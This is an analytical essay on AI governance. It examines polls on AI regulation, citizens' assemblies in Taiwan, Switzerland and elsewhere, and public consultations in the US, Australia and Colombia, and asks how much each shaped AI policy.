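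*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines support for pausing AI development with support for pausing data centre construction. Someone who only wants to stop a data centre from raising her electricity bill could support the pause without having any view on how companies train their models.

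### Altman's "bad things"

Austin uses these polls against a remark Altman made to Politico in October. When the interviewer, Brendan Bordelon, asked about OpenAI's differences with Anthropic, Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between them, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026). He contrasted Anthropic's stricter guardrails with OpenAI's belief that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for "people having the agency". Sunil (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* that Altman rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control in the same interview.

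In context, the remark is less extreme than the headlines made it sound. Every society that allows cars accepts some bad things, and Britain's nuclear regulator published a table of how many deaths it would tolerate. Altman's concern for agency is also legitimate, because a model that refuses more requests leaves its users with fewer choices.

Austin says that the vast majority of people wouldn't accept this trade. The polls show that most people would put the balance closer to safety than it is now, but they don't establish Austin's claim, because none of them asked how much harm people would accept or for what benefit. Altman's formula also leaves out who suffers the bad things. They may not be the users who have the agency, as when a chatbot helps a user defraud someone of her savings.

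Altman's other statements make it harder to tell how much his company and the public disagree. In August he said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports. In September he agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace itself. On speed, the leaders of two major AI companies say roughly what most Americans say. President Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, according to Austin.

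These decision-makers have chosen mostly voluntary measures. In late September, the heads of the frontier companies signed a White House accord, described in its text as "morally binding", that lets them regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up and will fund the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Austin objects that nobody will oversee the new body, whereas a government agency oversees the stockbrokers' one.

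### How much depends on the question

The share of people who say AI is moving too fast was about 14 points higher in the AP-NORC poll than in the one for Bores's group, although both took place in September. Sampling error alone can't explain a gap that large. One poll covered all adults and the other registered voters, and small differences in wording may explain the rest. Bores's group wants tighter rules but got the lower number, so sponsors don't always get the result that suits them better.

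The format of a question can matter even more. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, voters preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. In the conjoint experiment, a harder test of that preference, Americans still chose safety over innovation, but by a smaller margin of about 65% to 35%.

The preference for government control nearly disappears when people have to choose between government and industry. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But Americans in the conjoint experiment chose government rules over technology firms' rules only about 52% of the time. In the Fox News poll, slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).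 People seem to want both involved, which is compatible with a strong regulator but also with something like the companies' new standards body.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports broad support for a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But when CNBC offered the option of letting companies keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement chose it and 27% chose a pause (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). MAGA supporters aren't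 typical voters, but many other people who back a pause might also settle for regulation if a poll offered it.

Mentioning a drawback, or removing one, can also change people's answers. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for banning new data centres across a state softens when companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Many opponents would evidently accept data centres on some terms. A Quinnipiac poll that Austin cites did mention a drawback of AI safety, and 86% supported independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". But a slowdown isn't a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast. Pollsters could ask a harder question, such as whether these people would still want the standards if they delayed a cancer drug by a year or let a Chinese company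 take the lead.

### Where the gap holds up

A gap between the public's wishes and actual policy is convincing if it appears in polls with different sponsors and wording, and if it lasts. The demand for more regulation meets both conditions. Annenberg and the Wall Street Journal both found majorities for it. In July, the polling company Verasight let 1,000 adults pick from seven policy ideas, and only 8.7% chose doing nothing (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that broader views of AI stayed stable between Annenberg's spring survey and a later one, even as opposition to local data centres rose 12 points to 61%.

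The most specific gap between what the public wants and what the government has chosen concerns checks on advanced models. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review. The following week, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process". According to the Miami Herald, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported it. A separate survey of voters in battleground areas found overwhelming support for a government-designed safety test (*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, Washington Examiner).

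| Measure | What the public wants | Current choice | Is there a stable gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation of AI in the US | Majorities want it, though only narrowly among Republicans | No federal law on frontier AI | Yes |
| Formal review of advanced models | Majorities in every party group | Voluntary review | Probably, but an advocacy group ran the clearest poll |
| Slower development | Between half and two-thirds say AI is moving too fast | Trump opposes a slowdown; company leaders want one | Yes with the president, less clearly with the companies |
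| A pause or a ban on superintelligence | Majorities in some polls, a minority of MAGA supporters | Neither | It depends on the alternatives offered |
| Government rules instead of company rules | A slight preference in the US | Mostly company rules | Not a clear one |
| International rules | Popular in five of the seven countries | Mostly national rules | Not in the US or China |

None of this covers the details that would determine how safe a model is, such as the level of risk at which a company must stop. OpenAI's own survey found far more agreement than disagreement with its rules for how a chatbot should answer.

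Even a stable gap may put little pressure on politicians. In the poll Gold describes, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. When people think about AI, their priorities often differ from those of AI safety researchers. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), a survey for the think tank Third Way, found that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The most popular idea in the Verasight poll, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money out to all Americans. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many of those who want stricter rules may not know whom to vote for.

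## What have citizens' assemblies on AI proposed, and what was adopted?

Citizens' assemblies offer evidence on whether people without technical training can judge AI safety measures once they know more about them, and whether anyone in power acts on their conclusions. Polls leave both of these disputed questions open. Supporters often point to Taiwan, where an assembly met in March 2024 and the legislature passed two relevant laws within four months.

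### Taiwan's assembly and the deepfake advertisements

When Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister, scammers were using AI to make online ads with fake images of real people. Tang says the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people who were statistically representative of the population. They met online in groups of ten. Software ran the discussions, and an idea advanced only if its author convinced the other nine people.

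In an interview on archive.tw, Tang gives examples of what most participants wanted. They wanted political ads to carry a digital signature and platforms to check who their advertisers are. They also wanted a platform to be liable if it ran an unsigned ad that cheated someone, and they wanted Taiwan to slow down connections to the servers of any foreign platform that refused to accept liability. The legislature passed a law on digital signatures in May and an anti-fraud law in July. According to Tang, there were essentially no deepfake ads in Taiwan by 2025.

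The organisers' report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, describes a rather different agenda. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run a deliberative poll, the method Meta used for its community forums. Participants spent one afternoon on four topics, which also appear in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. The first was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", help users maintain it, and raise standards.

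None of the topics was fraud or advertising. The organisers wrote the proposals that participants rated, and the ones they report include neither identity checks on advertisers nor compensation for victims. The closest is a proposal to fine platforms heavily for damaging information integrity by misusing AI, which 85.5% supported. Participants may well have discussed scam ads in their groups, but the published results support only the general idea that platforms should be held responsible, which is much less specific than the list in Tang's interview.

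The participants also resembled the population less closely than Tang suggests. Fewer than 1% of the text messages got a valid reply, 1,760 in all. The organisers balanced the group by age, sex and region, but 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree. The organisers wanted about 54% of participants to be people who need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% were. The assembly included very few people who rarely use computers, who may be easier to fool with a fake video.

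### What the government had already planned

The government had been working on most of these measures for a year or more.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The cabinet issues its anti-fraud strategy |
| April 2023 | The cabinet proposes platform liability for fraudulent investment ads |
| October 2023 | The government announces fines for platforms that leave such ads up |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang urges legislators to pass the electronic signature bill |
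| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it |

The second entry is the most important. *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to “Three Anti-Scam Laws”* (Tseng and Huang) summarises what the cabinet proposed 11 months before the assembly. Platforms would have to name the people who placed and paid for online investment ads, and remove illegal ads once they knew about them. A platform that failed to do so would be jointly liable to the victims. By October 2023, the police could give a platform 24 hours to remove a suspect ad. The fine was NT$120,000 (about US$4,000) for each violation, and five times that after the fifth. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the targets included ads misusing the name of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

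Tang had also supported the signature law before the assembly met. At a legislative committee meeting 16 days earlier, Tang blamed generative AI for a rise in fraud and hoped the bill would pass quickly to make impersonation harder, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The July law went further than the earlier rules. In late May, advertisers had to register under their real names for political ads but not for commercial ones (Taipei Times, 2024). The new law requires platforms to verify the identity of advertisers and their funders, write a fraud prevention plan, and publish a yearly transparency report, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The assembly may have encouraged ministers to extend the rules from investment ads to all ads, but nothing in the ministry's report shows that it did. The ministry says only that the event would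 "correspond to" the cabinet's draft, which is a much weaker claim than Tang's. Liu's (2024) case record, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, but no change in the law.

Tang argues more convincingly that, because no party had a majority in the legislature, evidence that ordinary people agreed on the measures might have helped the bills pass. But the opposition was already demanding action. At the same committee meeting in March, an opposition legislator criticised Tang's ministry because fraud cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023. The assembly may have made the law somewhat easier to pass, but it is very unlikely to be the reason Taiwan has one.

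A lesser-known result is more directly linked to the assembly. Almost 88% of participants wanted Taiwan's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet standards of information integrity. On 17 April, large foreign technology companies discussed the participants' opinions and responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to the centre, though this was not a commitment. Evaluation of language models was already partly under way, since the centre had opened in December 2023 with them as its first subject.

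### Did the scam ads stop?

Tang's claim about deepfake ads is hard to check because most Taiwanese figures cover scams of every kind. By July 2026, the government's website for reporting online scams had received more than a million reports, and officials had got over 500,000 items taken down, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026). Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, according to company figures reported in 蘇 (2026), *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. These figures show that scammers were still placing ads in enormous numbers, but not that the law failed, because removals can also rise when a platform gets better at finding fraud.

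Opposition legislators think the ministry enforces the law too leniently. In September 2026, they said that fraud had cost people NT$164.3bn (about US$5bn) in two years and that 90% of scam ads came from Meta's platforms. According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, the fines averaged NT$31,000 (about US$1,000) a case, although the law allows up to NT$100m. Fines that small give a company of Meta's size little reason to change.

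The duty to verify advertisers had some effect. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* summarises internal documents in which Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2bn and up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta's analysts accepted that this would greatly reduce scam ads, but the company decided to do it only where the law required it, as in Taiwan and Singapore. Whoever deserves credit for the idea, Taiwan's rules gave people a safeguard that Meta was unwilling to provide where the law did not require it.

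Meta's part in writing those rules is better documented than the assembly's. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1m for not disclosing who had made and funded certain ads, and said it had consulted the company on the law and the regulations under it, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

### What an afternoon of discussion changed

Taiwan's assembly offers more useful evidence on whether lay people can judge safety measures. Before and after the discussions, 436 participants completed the same questionnaire, scoring each proposal from 0 to 10. The organisers counted a score of 6 or more as agreement.

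| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Government should impose heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone fixes them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should label posts they detect as AI-generated | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
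| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |

*The "before" figures come from subtracting the reported change from the "after" figure.*

Before the discussions, the proposal to disclose algorithms was about as popular as the others. Afterwards, more than a quarter of participants had stopped supporting it, while support for fines and labels fell by less than five points. Participants evidently judged this proposal separately rather than just becoming more or less keen on regulation in general. There are good reasons to treat it differently, since publishing an algorithm can help scammers get around it. But the ministry's report doesn't say what changed their minds. If one of the eight experts who answered questions spoke strongly against disclosure, the drop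 might reflect deference to that expert.

The participants also became more aware that AI has both benefits and drawbacks. The proportion who saw a negative effect on daily life more than doubled, while the proportion who saw a positive one also rose. The average number of knowledge questions they answered correctly rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.97. The report describes no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without taking part, so some of the changes could come from news coverage or from seeing the questions a second time.

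The questionnaire had a more basic weakness, which it shared with many polls. The first topic asked people to weigh self-regulation against government supervision, but they rated the two separately, so even participants who understood the choice didn't have to make it. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must therefore have agreed with both, although only one of them can have primary responsibility. A minister could cite these results in support of either policy.

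Trust in the digital ministry, which had commissioned the event, rose by nine points to 68% over the afternoon. Critics of consultation would see this as an authority gaining legitimacy before doing anything in return. The rise could equally be a reasonable response to a ministry that asked for people's views and gave them good information.

### Forty people in Lausanne

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports the results. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies to a survey about AI. Of those who replied, 177 were willing to take part in the assembly, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. The assembly met for four days over two weekends.

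Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university education and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery partly corrected for this. People with a university education made up 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. The organisers don't list attitudes to AI among the characteristics they balanced, so the members may have been unusually interested in AI.

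Unlike the participants in Taiwan, the Swiss members chose their own subjects. They began with eight groups of issues, reduced them to five by merging some and dropping one, and wrote proposals for each. The final report contains 20 proposals, some addressed to politicians and others to society at large.

| Issue | What the members asked politicians to do |
|---|---|
| Role of the state | Create a federal AI office and fund AI research for the long term |
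| Access and education | Set up expert centres for training and prevention, and spend more on sport, theatre and clubs |
| Work | Tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and rethink support for people changing careers |
| Origin of content | Recognise a label for work made by humans, and strengthen copyright |
| Responsible use | Pass a law with an independent audit body, and create a task force against cybercrime |

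These are sensible ideas, and the tax on providers would make AI companies pay part of the costs they cause. But the members explained how to carry out only a few of the proposals. They wanted the audit body to check "ethical compliance", for example, but didn't specify what a company would have to do to pass. Forty people can't produce much more than this in four days if they spend the first on introductions and only the last on drafting.

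The proposals hardly address the most dangerous models. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate its development strictly. In their preamble, the members call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but none of their proposals would restrict what a developer may build or release. Perhaps they thought Switzerland could do little about companies in California. They may also have focused on the topics they had heard most about.

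The choice of witnesses may have influenced what the members concluded. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introduction to AI and spoke again on the second day. Members also heard from two national politicians and a speaker from a Swiss digital policy group, among others. In one proposal, members asked for lasting research funding and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build, as example recipients. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone pushed them. But it is hard to tell what they would have concluded after hearing from different experts. On average, members viewed AI more favourably by the end, and that change may also have depended on who spoke.

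No public authority commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to its proposals. The report records no official reply and calls the proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection. The Swiss government had already said in February 2025 that it would prepare a draft AI law by the end of 2026. If that draft includes stronger oversight, as the assembly proposed, the organisers would have trouble showing that the assembly had caused it.

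### Belgium's panel came after the negotiations

In the first half of 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of the EU's member states, a panel backed by the Belgian government met over three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about AI. Its 60 members were chosen by lot. Negotiators had already settled the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could comment on how Europe applied the law but had almost no chance of changing the law itself. Belgium also lost most of its special influence over the EU's agenda when its turn as chair ended that June.

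A panel that met a year earlier could have argued for keeping the duty to consult affected people, which the negotiators removed.

### Paris collected 120,000 votes

The consultation before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris reached many more people by leaving out the lottery and the discussion. Anyone could vote on short proposals or add one on a website run by Make.org, a French participation platform. 11,661 people cast about 120,000 votes, or roughly ten each. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, consulted more than 200 experts at the same time.

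The organisers drew five priorities from these responses, including more scientific cooperation on AI risks, a public report card on companies' commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, and mandatory standards for energy efficiency. The Future Society presents the views of citizens and experts together, so it is hard to know which of these priorities the public asked for. The report card, for example, is unlikely to have come from people who clicked "agree" on ten short statements.

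The summit delivered the proposals that required nothing of companies. It launched a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400m, and a voluntary coalition on AI and the environment. About 60 countries signed a declaration that sets no thresholds for dangerous models and no efficiency standards, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The foundation fits what participants wanted, but France had made AI in the public interest one of the summit's themes before the consultation. The consultation appears to have changed nothing on the two requests that would have limited what developers do.

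The votes in Paris showed which short statements were popular among people who happened to visit a website, but not whether they would still agree after hearing the other side. In Taiwan, support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points in one afternoon of discussion, which suggests that some of the most popular statements in a consultation like the one in Paris would lose support if people discussed them.

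### Ireland's assembly is still a recommendation

Ireland has more experience with citizens' assemblies than almost any other country. In 2017, an assembly recommended a much more liberal abortion law than most politicians had expected, and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. The assembly influenced the law even though its recommendation differed from the government's plans.

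An Irish parliamentary committee first asked for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the request in its second report in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is part of the government, said that the government "must establish" the assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have set it up yet.

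The same committee recommended opening a National AI Office by August 2026. A count of the committee's successes would include the office, although the government had already announced that date in September 2025.

In Britain, too, the idea has so far led mainly to requests for an assembly. Participants at an Edinburgh event attended by 99 officials, academics, business people and members of the public called for a permanent national assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

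### Why counts of adopted proposals overstate influence

Assemblies on other subjects have a longer record. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), the OECD found that authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55 cases it could check, out of nearly 300. The share is probably lower among the other cases, because officials who ignored an assembly have little reason to keep track of its recommendations.

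Estimates of how many proposals from France's climate convention were adopted vary widely depending on who counts. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149. Ministers later said most of the others were at least partly under way, while the environmental news site Reporterre counted only about 10% as adopted in full. The convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

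The convention's proposal on domestic flights explains some of the disagreement. Members wanted to end flights wherever a lower-carbon alternative took less than four hours. Parliament lowered the limit to two and a half hours, which left only three routes to ban. Ministers could call the proposal partly adopted, while Reporterre could call it watered down. Air France had already given up those three routes in 2020, before the law passed, as a condition of a government bailout.

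*Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), by Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues, examines the reasons for such choices by following 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain. Authorities were most likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, didn't challenge existing policy and had support within the municipality. Proposals from well-organised exercises also did better.

This suggests that, of the Swiss proposals, awareness courses and local events are likely to be adopted and the tax on AI providers is unlikely to be. Suppose a government adopted 12 of the 20 proposals, all of them courses, events, labels or research grants, but had already planned nine of those 12. It could announce that it had accepted 60% of what citizens asked for. The assembly would have influenced at most three decisions, or 15% of its proposals, and none of the three would have cost an AI company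 anything.

Counting adopted proposals can also miss some of an assembly's influence. An assembly might persuade officials to drop a bad plan, or a party might take up its ideas years later. In AI, though, the bigger risk is overstating influence, because most proposals so far have been general enough to match something a government was already doing.

Governments could make an assembly's influence much easier to see by publishing their plans before it meets. Taiwan did this by accident. The cabinet's proposals of April 2023 are on record, so anyone can see that platform liability predated the assembly and that the extension to ordinary commercial ads came afterward. If the digital ministry had published its draft law on 22 March 2024 and a list of changes in May, people could also see whether the 447 participants influenced that extension.

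## Do government consultations change AI policy?

Before a US federal agency issues a binding rule, the law normally requires it to publish a draft, let anyone comment in writing, and consider the comments. This procedure, called notice and comment, dates from 1946. People can compare the draft with the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

Many consultations on AI are looser than this. An agency can issue a request for comment or information without proposing a rule, and the law doesn't require it to answer what people send. These requests appear in the Federal Register, a daily government journal that few people read except for work.

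### Three calls for comment

Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They classified everyone who replied and looked at what each government told the public.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | June–August 2023 | February–March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
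| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and researchers | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Information provided | A discussion paper and links to related documents | Background, definitions and 52 questions | A draft that the call didn't link to |

Colombia's ministry posted its call for comments on social media five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The final roadmap came out six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but it didn't identify any changes.

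Australia made more effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. During the consultation, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used automation to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people keener to comment.

They conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, and that policymakers "are not really listening". They complain that less than 1% of each population took part, but 1% is an unreasonable standard, since it would have meant more than three million comments in the United States. Their complaint about who took part is stronger. Most respondents already followed AI policy or had a direct stake in it, and hardly any were consumers.

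### Were American officials listening?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the US consultation, which concerned open-weight (downloadable) models. Aaronson (2025) examined only this consultation in an earlier paper, *Talking to a Brick Wall*, and found that NTIA's final report included no details about the public's response. NTIA also cancelled a meeting at which she had hoped to ask why.

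Aaronson is right that the report doesn't summarise the comments, but wrong that it leaves them out. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA says it based its findings "in large part" on the comments and two public events. (NTIA counted 332 comments, including duplicates that Aaronson removed.) The endnotes quote many commenters by name, including some who disagree with each other. For example, one commenter estimated that open models take six months to a year to catch up with closed ones, another estimated about a year and a half, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

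Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, but most of the commenters NTIA quotes are companies, trade associations, campaign groups and research organisations. An artist or teacher who wrote in would have trouble finding out whether anyone had considered her argument. It would be fairer to criticise NTIA for listening mainly to organisations than for not listening.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

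Most commenters supported open models, though many also listed risks. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting open models for now, which matched the balance of comments. NTIA was more cautious than some companies wanted because it kept the option of restricting them later.

The recommendation also matched what NTIA had said beforehand. Two months before the call opened, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, announced that the review would seek "to maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms". The final report presents its approach as continuing a longstanding US policy of favouring wide access to digital technology. NTIA might well have recommended the same thing even if nobody had written in.

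The commenters may not have represented the public either. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, 47% opposed making powerful models open-source and 23% supported it. The AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter rules, published the poll, and the question mentioned both biological weapons and the argument for sharing AI's benefits. Even so, if the comments swayed NTIA, they may have moved it further from public opinion.

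The best evidence that comments influenced NTIA concerns its reasoning. Seventeen commenters quoted in a single endnote urged it to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Davidson said in March 2024 that officials had "already learned" this, and NTIA used marginal risk to weigh the evidence throughout its report. This test matters for safety because it makes restrictions harder to justify. If officials hadn't planned to use it, the comments changed how they reached their decision, whether or not they changed the outcome.

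### Australia proposes guardrails, then drops them

Aaronson and Moreno rate Australia no more responsive than Colombia, which seems harsh given their own evidence. In January 2024, the Australian government published a response that matched concerns from the submissions with planned actions. The government also set up a temporary expert group to help design mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings.

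That September, the government proposed ten guardrails and consulted the public again. The guardrails would have required organisations to test their systems, keep records, make sure people could intervene, and let anyone affected by a decision challenge it. The government asked whether to add these duties to existing laws, pass a framework law, or write a separate AI act. In November, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the economy. At that point, the 2023 consultation would probably have seemed a success.

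The following August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws covered the harms. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then relied on existing laws instead of introducing the guardrails.

In its March reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) justified this approach by saying that Australia already has "robust" laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety, which should remain the foundation for dealing with AI. A new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8m over four years, will test frontier models and help regulators keep the laws up to date, but it "will not be a regulator". The reply doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails or explain why ministers gave them up.

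Relying on existing laws is defensible, because a separate AI act could duplicate them and leave companies unsure which rules apply. But someone denied a job by a discriminatory hiring model can usually use discrimination law only afterwards, whereas the guardrails would have required testing first. In its 2024 response, the government had acknowledged concerns that existing laws didn't do enough to prevent harm.

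The Robodebt inquiry has had more lasting results. The government accepted its recommendations on automated decisions and is drafting a common legal framework for using such decisions in public services. Under a separate privacy reform, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate from 10 December 2026. The inquiry, a royal commission, had documented unlawful treatment of welfare recipients, which was much harder for the government to dismiss than 510 submissions about possible harms.

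### Ten thousand replies to the White House

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Paul McCartney, Sam Altman and the governor of New York wrote or co-signed replies. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates research on information technology, published 10,068 responses.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 93% came from individuals. More than nine in ten of these were very short and negative, and about 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP selected 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas. Its AI extracted 4,784 recommendations, including 1,129 on infrastructure and 605 on gathering evidence about risks.

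This kind of sorting helps an official find a workable proposal among thousands of pages, but it also favours people who write like policy advisers. An illustrator who says only that AI companies stole her work has made a serious complaint, but it contains no "recommendation" to extract. Among the organisations, the think tank found that frontier developers tended to ask for infrastructure and deregulation and to avoid discussing civil rights and evidence of risks.

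IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments from 755 organisations with the plan published that July.

| Common request from organisations | What the plan did |
|---|---|
| AI education and job training | Included it |
| More data centres and energy | Included it, and went further by cutting environmental rules |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Included it |
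| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Left them out |
| A national privacy law | Left it out |
| Guidance on copyright | Left it out |

The plan also prioritised fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned, and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with burdensome AI rules.

The requests that succeeded mostly matched what the administration already wanted. A presidential order had set the goal of American "dominance" in AI before the consultation began, and the administration asked commenters how to avoid burdensome requirements on companies. Comments in favour of mandatory safeguards therefore conflicted with the consultation's aim in a way that comments in favour of data centres did not. Even some organisations that shared the administration's priorities saw a need for guardrails, but the plan contained none, only some support for research and testing.

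When the White House (2025) released the comments, it said their "huge volume" reflected Americans' "deep interest" in the future of AI. Nearly all the individual comments were about copyright, but the plan didn't mention it, even to explain why the government wouldn't act on it.

### Evidence, not votes

Officials have good reasons not to count comments as votes. People who comment are not a random sample, and an organised campaign can send thousands of copies of the same letter, or now use AI to make each copy look different. A single comment that reveals a flaw in a draft can be more useful than all of those letters. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

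*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an agency could use AI to group comments by the issue they raise, and count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares without treating each one as separate technical evidence. For the Action Plan, this would have put copyright at the top of the list of issues to answer without determining the answer.

Citing more evidence may not give commenters more influence over policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government initiatives on AI. Governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. But earlier research on other federal rules, which the paper reviews, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on the final text. Perhaps their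 comments contained better arguments, but lobbying could also explain their influence.

Counting citations also misses what exposed people know. Tran and colleagues excluded more than 10,000 comments, mainly because they were short, and about 80% of the excluded comments came from individuals. A claimant who describes how a benefits system wrongly rejected her is giving evidence, even if she cites nothing. Evidence also can't settle how much risk people should have to accept. Comments are a poor guide to public opinion on that question, so an agency would do better to commission a poll or a citizens' assembly.

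### Making officials give reasons

Only 32% of people across OECD countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite. When officials reject popular comments, they could at least be required to explain why. Their explanations would show people which arguments they had considered and give people something specific to challenge, without giving commenters a veto.

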